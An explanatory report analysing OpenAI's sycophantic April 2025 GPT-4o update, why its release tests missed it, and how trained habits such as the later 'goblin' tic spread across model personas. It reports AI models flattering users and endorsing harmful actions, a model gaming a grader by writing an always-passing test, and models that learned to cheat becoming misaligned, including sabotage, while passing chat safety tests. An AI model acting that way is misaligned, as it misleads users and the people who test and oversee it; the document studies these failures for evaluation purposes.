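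The most serious claims about GPT-4o cover a much longer period than the days when HH was in use. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it in ChatGPT, in several versions, until February 2026. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, has compiled about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o, and there are also lawsuits.

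Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. His parents later sued OpenAI. Whatever part ChatGPT played, the April update can't explain how those conversations started, because they began weeks before it.

To attribute a particular harm to HH, an investigator would need to show that the person was using that version at the time and that GG would have answered differently. The update could still have made some existing crises worse. Someone who became delusional in March and kept talking to ChatGPT through the last weekend of April may have received more encouragement than before, but an investigator would need their dated conversations to find out.

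The same problem affects claims that the model helped people. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April. The month alone is not enough to tell which version he was using.

A sycophantic GPT-4o could still harm people after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who used ChatGPT for many hours a day through the spring and summer of 2025 while it affirmed their false beliefs. From 29 April onwards, those people were talking to GG or a later version, not the withdrawn update.

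## Why did the release tests not stop the April 2025 update?

OpenAI put HH, the April update, through its usual release checks, and most of the results were good. None of the formal tests measured sycophancy. Some of the staff who talked to the model thought something was off, but they had no test results to support that impression, and OpenAI released HH because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI made the mistakes of not measuring a trait it already knew about and of overruling the staff who had noticed a problem.

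### Tests for other problems

OpenAI wrote on 2 May 2025 that its offline evaluations "generally looked good", especially those testing behaviour. It published no scores. Although the offline evaluations covered personality, nothing in the release process specifically tracked sycophancy. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the process.

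Sycophancy was a known risk by April 2025. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write in their New York Times investigation that a researcher had warned of "sycophant models" in 2021 and that Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was working on its own tests but had not finished them. It could have used other people's tests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points to two public sets of test prompts, both older than the update.

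One of these sets comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), and it shows how simple such a test can be. The researchers asked five assistants to comment on a poem, an argument or a solution to a maths problem, then asked again with an added line such as "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem". The text was the same, so any consistent difference in the comments had to come from the user's stated opinion. The comments were reliably more positive when the user liked the work and more negative when the user disliked it. In another test, the researchers answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

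These prompts might not have caught HH. The poem test measures how much the model's comments depend on the user's opinion, so a model that praised every poem extravagantly could still score well. To detect that kind of flattery, a tester has to compare the model's answers with an outside standard, such as those of an earlier version or of human advisers. Still, a model that validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger would probably have done badly on at least some of the public tests, and running them would have been inexpensive.

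The safety evaluations also failed to stop HH. OpenAI has not published the results, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company had shortlisted the versions with the highest scores on intelligence and safety. The tests that could block a launch mostly measured whether the model refused dangerous requests from malicious users. The person who told ChatGPT about stopping their medication wanted approval and had not asked for anything the model was supposed to refuse.

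OpenAI tested high-stakes questions about suicide and health, but it has not explained why these tests did not cover the medication case. The test prompts may have asked for advice, whereas the user announced a decision already made. Conversation length may also have mattered. OpenAI acknowledged later in 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, which a test made of single questions would not show.

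Georgetown Law also cites a Financial Times report, published two weeks before the release, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for its safety testing. There is no evidence that the cuts affected HH in particular. More time on tests for malicious use would not have revealed that the model flattered users.

### What the A/B test rewarded

The A/B test was the most influential check and probably the most misleading. OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and tried a handful of them on some users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Four employees told them that users preferred the responses of the standout version, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

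By then, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. A spokesperson said OpenAI pays attention to it because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That inference is reasonable for a search engine but weaker for a product that people also use for companionship, since they may return because it flatters them.

OpenAI already had some evidence that a rising return rate doesn't prove users are doing well. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had run a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may use a chatbot more.

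The A/B test also had a flaw specific to this update. It counted thumbs-up ratings, which HH's training had rewarded, so it was much less independent of the training than it looked. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved.

Choosing between several versions made this worse. If five candidates are equally competent but differ in how much they flatter, and users slightly prefer flattery, an A/B test will tend to pick one of the more flattering ones. The test then adds another round of selection for user approval instead of checking the training.

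### How an average hides the damage

Even a trial in which users recognised bad answers could have missed the problem, because the result is an average over all conversations and flattery does little harm in most of them. Someone who wants a recipe or a cover letter may enjoy a friendlier assistant and be no worse off.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that flattery does damage in 2% of conversations. Users prefer the new version in 55% of the ordinary conversations and in none of the damaging ones. Its overall share of preferences is:

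0.98 × 0.55 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.539

The new version still wins, with 53.9%, and would keep winning until the damaging conversations made up about 9% of all conversations (0.91 × 0.55 ≈ 0.50). Someone who saw only the overall score would have no reason to suspect a problem, because a harmless version that users liked slightly less could also score 53.9%.

The example is also too optimistic in assuming that users reject every damaging answer. Someone who has just been told they are right about everything may be delighted. If users prefer the new version in 70% of the damaging conversations, its overall share rises to 55.3%, so the damaging answers raise its score instead of lowering it.

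Rare, serious harm is even harder to detect in a small trial. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 100,000 people would include about 70 such users. Even if the new version made all of them worse and they all gave it a thumbs-down, the average rating would barely change.

A developer can avoid the averaging problem by separately scoring the conversations in which flattery matters, such as those about health or a quarrel. This only helps if the developer also stops relying on users to judge those conversations. OpenAI conceded that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show in enough detail how sycophantic HH was.

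### Do people prefer flattering answers?

Researchers had evidence on what makes people prefer one answer to another well before the April update. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the better answer in each pair. They used GPT-4 to label every pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's views, and then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen.

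Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Truthfulness also helped an answer. The effect of matching was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. But 6 points is enough to raise that probability from 50% to 56%, about the same advantage as in the invented example.

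Sharma and colleagues also compared answers that corrected a user's mistaken belief with well-written answers that confirmed it. Both people and the reward models trained on their choices usually preferred the truthful answer but sometimes preferred the sycophantic one, which is a weaker finding than the common claim that people prefer flattery to truth. The mistaken beliefs were factual, such as the belief that only volcanoes form mountains, so a careful rater could look them up, but a rater can't look up whether someone was right to stop speaking to their sister.

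Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in the journal Science, studied this more personal kind of flattery. They began by measuring how often 11 models affirmed what a user had done or proposed to do. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, along with seven open-weight models. The 11,587 prompts came from three sources:

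- 3,027 general requests for advice, which people had also answered.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts for which the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong.
- 6,560 statements about harmful actions, including deception and illegal conduct. In one, the writer considers pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

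A language model judged whether each answer explicitly approved or disapproved of the action. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. On the harmful statements, they endorsed the action 47% of the time. On the general requests, humans approved 39% of the time, and Cheng and colleagues report that the models' rate was 48% higher.

The headline figure is that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. According to Stanford University (2026), this figure combines the general requests and the Reddit posts. Although it reads like a ratio, it must be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. If the figure for general requests is also in points, the models affirmed users about 87% of the time on those requests.

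These rates exclude the majority of answers, which neither approved nor disapproved. A typical model gave a clear verdict on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. If it endorsed 47% of those, it explicitly approved of about a tenth of all the harmful actions, which is still a lot for actions like forgery and lying.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, having registered their plans in advance. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum. GPT-4o had sided with the writer in all four, although the forum's users had not. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or told them they were in the wrong. In one experiment, the researchers also made the reply either warm or neutral. In the other, they told participants that it came from either an AI or a person.

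In the third experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Roughly half got a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic replies in each experiment, in points on rating scales that mostly ran from 1 to 7.

| Participants' ratings | Imagined conflict, style varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
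|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received the critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic ones. One likely reason is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

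The last four rows matter most for release testing. Participants thought the sycophantic answers were better, trusted the source more and were more eager to return. These measures closely resemble those in OpenAI's A/B test, and they rose along with the harm.

A better survey question might not have solved this. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If OpenAI had asked its A/B testers whether HH was honest with them, many would presumably have said yes.

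The experiments have limits. All the participants were in the United States, and the Reddit forum's verdicts reflect the norms of its members. The researchers compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. The experiments also measured intentions after a single conversation and did not compare HH with other versions of GPT-4o. They still give good reason to doubt that a developer can tell from users' approval whether a model flatters too much.

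Users' preferences may not be the main reason models flatter. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of small open models after each stage of training, using three sycophancy benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, but before any training on people's preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

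Those models learned from published datasets rather than from the ratings of hundreds of millions of users, so the result doesn't refute OpenAI's explanation for HH. But it suggests that a developer who stopped training on thumbs-up ratings would still need to test for sycophancy.

### The warning and the decision

Expert spot checks were the only tests that picked up the problem, and the two main accounts of them differ. OpenAI wrote that some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style.

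Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion on Slack never became a formal finding. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had a much clearer warning than its own account suggests. It is unclear how much of that warning reached the people who approved the release. The Decoder later wrote that management had overridden the team because engagement took priority. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say only that performance metrics took priority, without identifying who made the decision.

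In the experiment that varied the style of the replies, Cheng and colleagues found that a warm, humanlike manner had no significant effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right. Endorsement changed their judgment, and its effect was just as strong in neutral prose. A tester who complained about too many exclamation marks had noticed a real problem, but OpenAI could have removed them all without fixing the sycophancy, which was more harmful.

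OpenAI says that it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". Described that way, launching sounds defensible, because people who have spent months with one version may find any new personality strange. If testers say that something feels off before every release, their complaint does little to help identify the bad updates, and a company that always held back an update in response would never release one. OpenAI has not published how often its testers raised such concerns about updates that turned out fine.

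The evidence for releasing the update was weaker than it looked. The offline evaluations and safety tests did not measure what the testers were complaining about, so good results on them did not show that the testers were wrong. The A/B test did not show this either. Users tend to like flattery, so a flattering model is more likely to win an A/B test than an equally capable candid one, and a strong result should, if anything, have made OpenAI slightly more suspicious.

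OpenAI could also have delayed the launch by a few days to run a sycophancy test on HH and the version it was replacing. The company has since called the launch "the wrong call", and Willison thought its biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the spot checks.

A sycophancy score alone might not have prevented the release, though. OpenAI did not usually block launches over hallucination or deception, and it might also have let good results on other tests outweigh a poor sycophancy score. A test needs a rule for what happens when a model fails it, and OpenAI promised such a rule only after the rollback.

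Much about the decision remains unknown. In July 2025, Georgetown Law was still asking who authorised the release, what score a model needed to pass and what internal reports said about sycophancy. Some answers may come from the courts or regulators. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention.

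### Is a fast rollback good enough?

OpenAI also offers the beginnings of a defence in its account, under the heading "Our evals won't catch everything". Developers can test only for traits that someone has thought of, and hundreds of millions of users will soon try things that no tester imagined. OpenAI could not reasonably have been expected to have a test for goblin metaphors, for example. On this view, a company should test for the worst dangers, release the update, watch what happens and reverse it quickly if something goes wrong.

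The April episode partly supports this view. The wide release exposed the problem, and OpenAI withdrew HH within days. Only a small number of people took part in the A/B test, and they were pleased on average, but complaints came quickly once everyone had HH. Holding back every update until nobody has any doubts would also delay improvements in areas such as science and coding.

OpenAI had foreseen sycophancy, so being unable to test for everything was a poor reason not to test for it. The company had a written rule against sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

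ChatGPT also has so many users that a problem discovered only after general release can affect a large number of vulnerable people. If 0.07% of its 500 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, the rate OpenAI later estimated, that would be 350,000 people. A trial with 1% of users would have reached about 3,500 of them. OpenAI could have kept HH at that level for another week or two, with little disadvantage to anyone, while it looked into what the testers had said. A longer trial would have helped only if the company had measured something other than approval and return visits.

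Fast rollback also depends on noticing the fault, and a model that flattered users more subtly than HH might have left every customer happy. GG, the sycophantic March version, had been in use for about a month without a rollback. OpenAI was poorly placed to find conversations that were going badly itself. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

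Restoring the old model does not help people who have already acted on the new one's advice. The participants in the live chat were less willing to make amends after only eight rounds of conversation. If someone decided to send an angry message or stop taking a medicine that weekend in April, the rollback on Tuesday did not reverse that decision. Georgetown Law asked whether OpenAI had ever told the people who received such replies that it considered the replies a safety concern. A recall of a faulty physical product normally includes a notice to buyers, and a rollback could include a notice to users.

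## How does a rewarded habit spread beyond the setting it was rewarded in?

A developer can reward a habit in only one setting, but the same weights produce the model's answers in every setting, so the training may change its answers in all of them. In the GPT-4o update, the thumbs-up ratings came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and the model's behavior changed in that same setting. OpenAI's later problem with goblins is better evidence of spread, because the reward behind it applied only to an optional personality that produced one response in forty. Controlled experiments show that narrow training can have broad effects but often doesn't.

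### The goblin investigation

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began investigating the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" 52%. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, and a rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be missing from almost every answer. The company did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

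A few months later, after the release of GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed many more mentions of creatures, and OpenAI looked at which conversations they came from. ChatGPT let users pick a style, and the "Nerdy" option added a system prompt that described the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told it to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

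To compare the two groups, divide each group's share of mentions by its share of responses:

- Nerdy responses: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7
- All other responses: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.34

The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere. (This doesn't mean that 78 times as many responses contained the word, since one answer can mention goblins repeatedly.)

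OpenAI argued that a general internet fad would have spread more evenly. That is reasonable, but the uneven spread alone does not show that training was responsible. A prompt that asks for playfulness might lead a model to mention goblins even if nobody had rewarded it for doing so, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games.

OpenAI used Codex, its programming assistant, to compare the reward scores that answers to the same task received in training with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with either word in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

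OpenAI did not say how many datasets it audited or how large the advantage was. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring creatures in 16 of them. If the reward were equally likely to favour creatures or not in each dataset, it would favour them in 16 or more of the 21 only about 1.3% of the time. The pattern is probably real, although OpenAI singled out this reward because it stood out from the others, so a chance result is somewhat more likely than the 1.3% suggests.

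It is less clear whether the reward favoured the creatures themselves, because answers with goblins may also have had more jokes and livelier metaphors. OpenAI could check by replacing each goblin with an equally playful metaphor without a creature and scoring the answer again, but it has not reported such a test. The distinction hardly matters for the habit's growth under the Nerdy prompt, because training reinforces whatever words a high-scoring answer contains.

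### From one personality to the rest

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. To find out whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked how often creature words appeared in answers with and without that prompt during training. Their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that mentions of goblins rose from 1 in 100 Nerdy answers to 3 in 100, and from 1 in 7,800 other answers to 3 in 7,800. Both rates tripled, though few people would notice the second increase, and goblins remained 78 times as common in Nerdy answers. If OpenAI's two rates rose in parallel throughout training, the reward can't have created much of the gap between them. More of it must have come from the Nerdy prompt, the people who chose it, or earlier training.

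OpenAI found that the two rates rose in parallel and inferred that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. That is plausible, but something else in the same training run could have raised both rates. As with the GPT-4o update, OpenAI has not reported a training run without the suspected reward.

OpenAI described a second route. Developers reuse some of the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If those answers mention goblins, the next round of training teaches the habit directly, and the model then writes more goblin answers for developers to reuse. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It later found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too. Frogs also appeared, but most mentions of them were legitimate.

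The search shows that the words were in the data, but OpenAI has not said how many of these examples came from Nerdy training or how much they contributed to the habit. Even a small bias could matter if it repeats. Suppose goblins appear in 0.1% of answers, such answers are twice as likely as others to end up in the next model's training examples, and each model reproduces the proportion in its examples. The rate would reach 0.8% after three generations, though each increase would look small.

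### Why GPT-5.5 inherited the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the former Nerdy users started getting ordinary answers, mentions of "goblin" should have fallen by about two-thirds. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it used these words more than GPT-5.4 did. The habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt, though it is still unclear how much of it came from the original reward and how much from the reused examples.

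Release testing clearly missed the earlier rise in goblin mentions, after GPT-5.1, since no evaluation had failed and OpenAI learned of it from complaints. But employees noticed GPT-5.5's goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and OpenAI released the model with an added instruction. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which forbade talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

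Users found the instruction within days of the release. Some had already noticed the model mentioning goblins while running GPT-5.5 with OpenClaw, a tool for delegating tasks to AI agents. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* (2026), one of them wrote that the model couldn't stop calling bugs "gremlins" and "goblins". OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the goblin references back. Like the emergency edit to GPT-4o's system prompt, the instruction hid a habit that was still in the weights.

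### A controlled goblin experiment

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later tested the spread of goblins under controlled conditions. The researchers had a language model write thousands of answers that mentioned goblins, then fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to imitate those answers. Every example in a training run had the same system prompt, and the researchers repeated the run with 15 different prompts. They then counted mentions of goblins under the training prompt and under other prompts.

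How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. When Qwen learned the habit under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under other prompts, a gap of 16.6 percentage points. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the gap was 61.9 points, and the habit appeared mostly under that prompt.

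On its own, this result counts against OpenAI's explanation. But a commercial model has been through many rounds of training, and Zhao and colleagues found that earlier rounds matter. They also trained some models on goblins twice, first without a system prompt and then under a specific one. The table gives averages over three specific prompts.

| Goblin training | Mentions under the specific prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
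|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training a fresh model under a specific prompt produced almost no goblins outside that prompt, but the same training raised the rate outside the prompt by about 22 points in a model that already had the habit. OpenAI's models may have already had the habit when a new round of Nerdy training began, because reused answers could have put goblins into their ordinary training examples. That would reconcile the two accounts, but OpenAI has not published enough about the order of its training to confirm it.

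Earlier training on goblins also made an unrelated habit spread more widely. When the researchers trained a fresh model to praise users' answers to arithmetic problems, its sycophancy was 20.7 points higher under the training prompt than elsewhere. When they gave the same training to a model already trained on goblins, the gap was 7.4 points. The side effects of an update may therefore depend on what the model learned from previous updates, which is a problem for developers who test each update on its own.

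All of these models learned from examples, whereas OpenAI's goblins began with reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues also ran one reinforcement learning experiment. They rewarded Qwen for solving programming problems, but a flaw in the grader let the model earn full marks by writing its own test that always passed. All the training used a prompt that described the model as an expert programmer, but the cheating spread well beyond that prompt. After training, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the same prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat.

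The researchers reduced the spread by adding a training penalty that grows as the new model's next-word probabilities differ more from the original model's when neither has a system prompt. With the penalty, Qwen trained to mention goblins under a "helpful assistant" prompt still did so in 61.0% of answers under that prompt, but in only 4.5% under other prompts. In the programming experiment, cheating fell to at most 0.2%, and the model kept most of its improvement in real problem-solving.

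A penalty like this would suit an optional personality such as Nerdy, where the developer wants everything else to stay the same. It would have been less useful for the GPT-4o updates, because OpenAI intended them to change the default personality.

### Persona vectors

Researchers can also look for these shifts inside a model, in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2025, called persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how it works. You start with a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and prompt the model to display it in some answers and suppress it in others. The persona vector is the average activation for the first group minus the average for the second. Adding the vector to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting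 it weakens the trait.

According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that these vectors can predict and control the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces. A developer can use them to check a dataset before training. If its answers lie further along the sycophancy vector than the model's own answers would, training on them will probably make the model more sycophantic. This check could reveal a problem even when no individual example looks like flattery.

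Other work suggests that some side effects are predictable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Zhao and colleagues calculated a vector for each system prompt and measured its distance from the vector for the model's default prompt. The further a training prompt was from the default, the more the habit tended to stay confined to that training prompt. The correlation between distance and confinement averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, which is useful for ranking prompts but not for forecasting how often goblins will appear.

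Measuring a model's internals does not necessarily give an earlier warning than testing its answers. Nghiem and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly. But according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, it detected a significant change at about the same point in training as the answers became measurably worse. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) acknowledges that it is still an open question whether a model's map of traits carries over to other models or survives fine-tuning.

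Like offline evaluations, the method covers only traits that someone thought to name. For a verbal tic such as the goblins, a program that compares how often each word appears before and after an update would need fewer resources and probably work better.

### Warmth, errors and sycophancy

Mentions of goblins are mostly harmless, but changing a model's tone can also cause more serious problems. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this with five models, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 model responses from real conversations to be warmer while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy, then fine-tuned the five models on the rewritten responses.

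The researchers gave the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models got more wrong on all four. Their error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average, from original rates of between 4% and 35%. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average.)

The researchers also added a personal remark or a mistaken belief to the questions. For example, a user might say that they were feeling down and that they thought the Earth was flat. The size of the gap depended on what the user had said:

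| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.24 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. Warm answers were also shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Something in the warm style therefore seems to be the cause, although the warm and cold rewrites may have differed in other ways.

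Standard tests would have missed most of this. The warm models refused harmful requests at similar rates to the originals and scored about the same on common benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who relied on those checks could release a friendlier model without knowing that it had become more likely to agree with a sad user's mistake.

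In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a warm tone by itself did not make people feel more in the right, but that result concerns how tone affects readers, not how training for warmth affects a model. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that warm writing may rarely contradict anyone, so a model that learns to imitate it could also learn to agree. They found similar but weaker and less consistent effects when they asked for warmth through a system prompt, so a developer who changes only the prompt should still check accuracy.

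### Emergent misalignment

Some narrow training has much worse side effects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then gave violent or power-seeking answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. The same code had little effect when the training examples presented it as educational, so its apparent purpose seems to have mattered.

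Later studies have found the effect much less widespread than the first reports suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They trained each model on both insecure and secure code so they could subtract the ordinary side effects of fine-tuning. Only two of the 12 became misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. In the original study, the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions its researchers picked for their interesting answers, but 6% on the 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

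Stopping training early may be a remedy, because the models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study mostly learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, the researchers could have stopped before it appeared and kept at least 90% of the coding skill.

Two other papers add reasons for caution. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the educational version of the code also raised misalignment above its starting level in a separate replication by Dickson. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and found more deception in every model. It also found less coherent answers, so some of what looks like a change of character may be a loss of ability.

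MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a related effect with reinforcement learning, which makes their result more relevant to commercial updates. A model that learned to cheat for reward on realistic coding tasks also became misaligned in other ways, including sabotage. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat tests but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. Release tests that resemble the safety-training prompts could miss this kind of misalignment.

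### How far small models can stand in for commercial ones

These experiments have controls that OpenAI's account of the goblins lacks, so they are better evidence about cause and effect. They show that a habit can spread from one prompt to others and that a change in style can affect accuracy, but not how often either happens in commercial updates.

The percentages from these experiments are a poor guide to what a typical commercial update would do, partly because the experiments trained so heavily on a single habit. Every example in the goblin experiment contained a goblin, and Ibrahim and colleagues made every response in their training set warmer. A commercial update usually mixes a slight bias with a great deal of other training. The proportion matters, since in Kaplan's tests misbehaviour grew with the share of harmful training data, at least when the model answered without reasoning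 first.

Model size could bias the results in either direction. Emergent misalignment was consistent only in the largest open models, so a test on a small one might have missed it. But in the warmth study, only the smallest model lost general knowledge. The warmth result is the easiest to apply to commercial assistants because it held in all five models, including GPT-4o. The goblin experiment used only two models, both far smaller than any OpenAI sells as its main assistant, and its results depended heavily on the prompt and on earlier training.

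OpenAI could settle much of this with its own data. It removed the Nerdy reward and filtered the training examples at around the same time, so if later models stop mentioning goblins, outsiders won't know which change was responsible. Training two otherwise identical models, one with only the reward removed and one with only the examples filtered, would show the effect of each change.

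## Which other updates changed tone or effort, and who noticed first?

Users complained about GPT-5.1's overfamiliar manner before OpenAI began counting the model's mentions of goblins, and most other documented shifts in tone or effort also came to light through user complaints. A developer's automated monitoring detected the change first in only one of the ten cases below. Some of the changes were deliberate but disliked by users, while others were side effects or mistakes.

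The table is based mainly on OpenAI's release notes and Anthropic's postmortems. Most of the complaints about ChatGPT are taken from press reports. The last column shows the time from the change to the first fix.

| Date of change | What changed | Intended? | Announced at the time? | Who noticed first | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 June 2025 | o4-mini: length of answers, and more flagged content | Length yes, flags no | No | OpenAI's automated monitoring | Under a week |
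| August 2025 | ChatGPT: GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and seemed colder | Replacement yes, coldness unclear | Replacement yes | Users | GPT-4o returned for paying users that month |
| August 2025 | Claude: three serving faults | No | No | Users | 8 to 30 days |
| 10 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking: less thinking time | Yes on two settings, no on Extended | No | Not disclosed | 25 days for Extended |
| By early 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant: therapeutic tone | Unclear | No | Users | Unknown; reduced on 3 March 2026 |
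| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant: teaser phrases | Unclear | No | Probably users | About 13 days |
| 4 March 2026 | Claude Code: lower default effort | Yes | Yes | Users | 34 days |
| 26 March 2026 | Claude Code: loss of earlier reasoning | No | No | Users | 15 days |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Code: instruction to write less | Brevity yes, worse code no | Unclear | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | 4 days |
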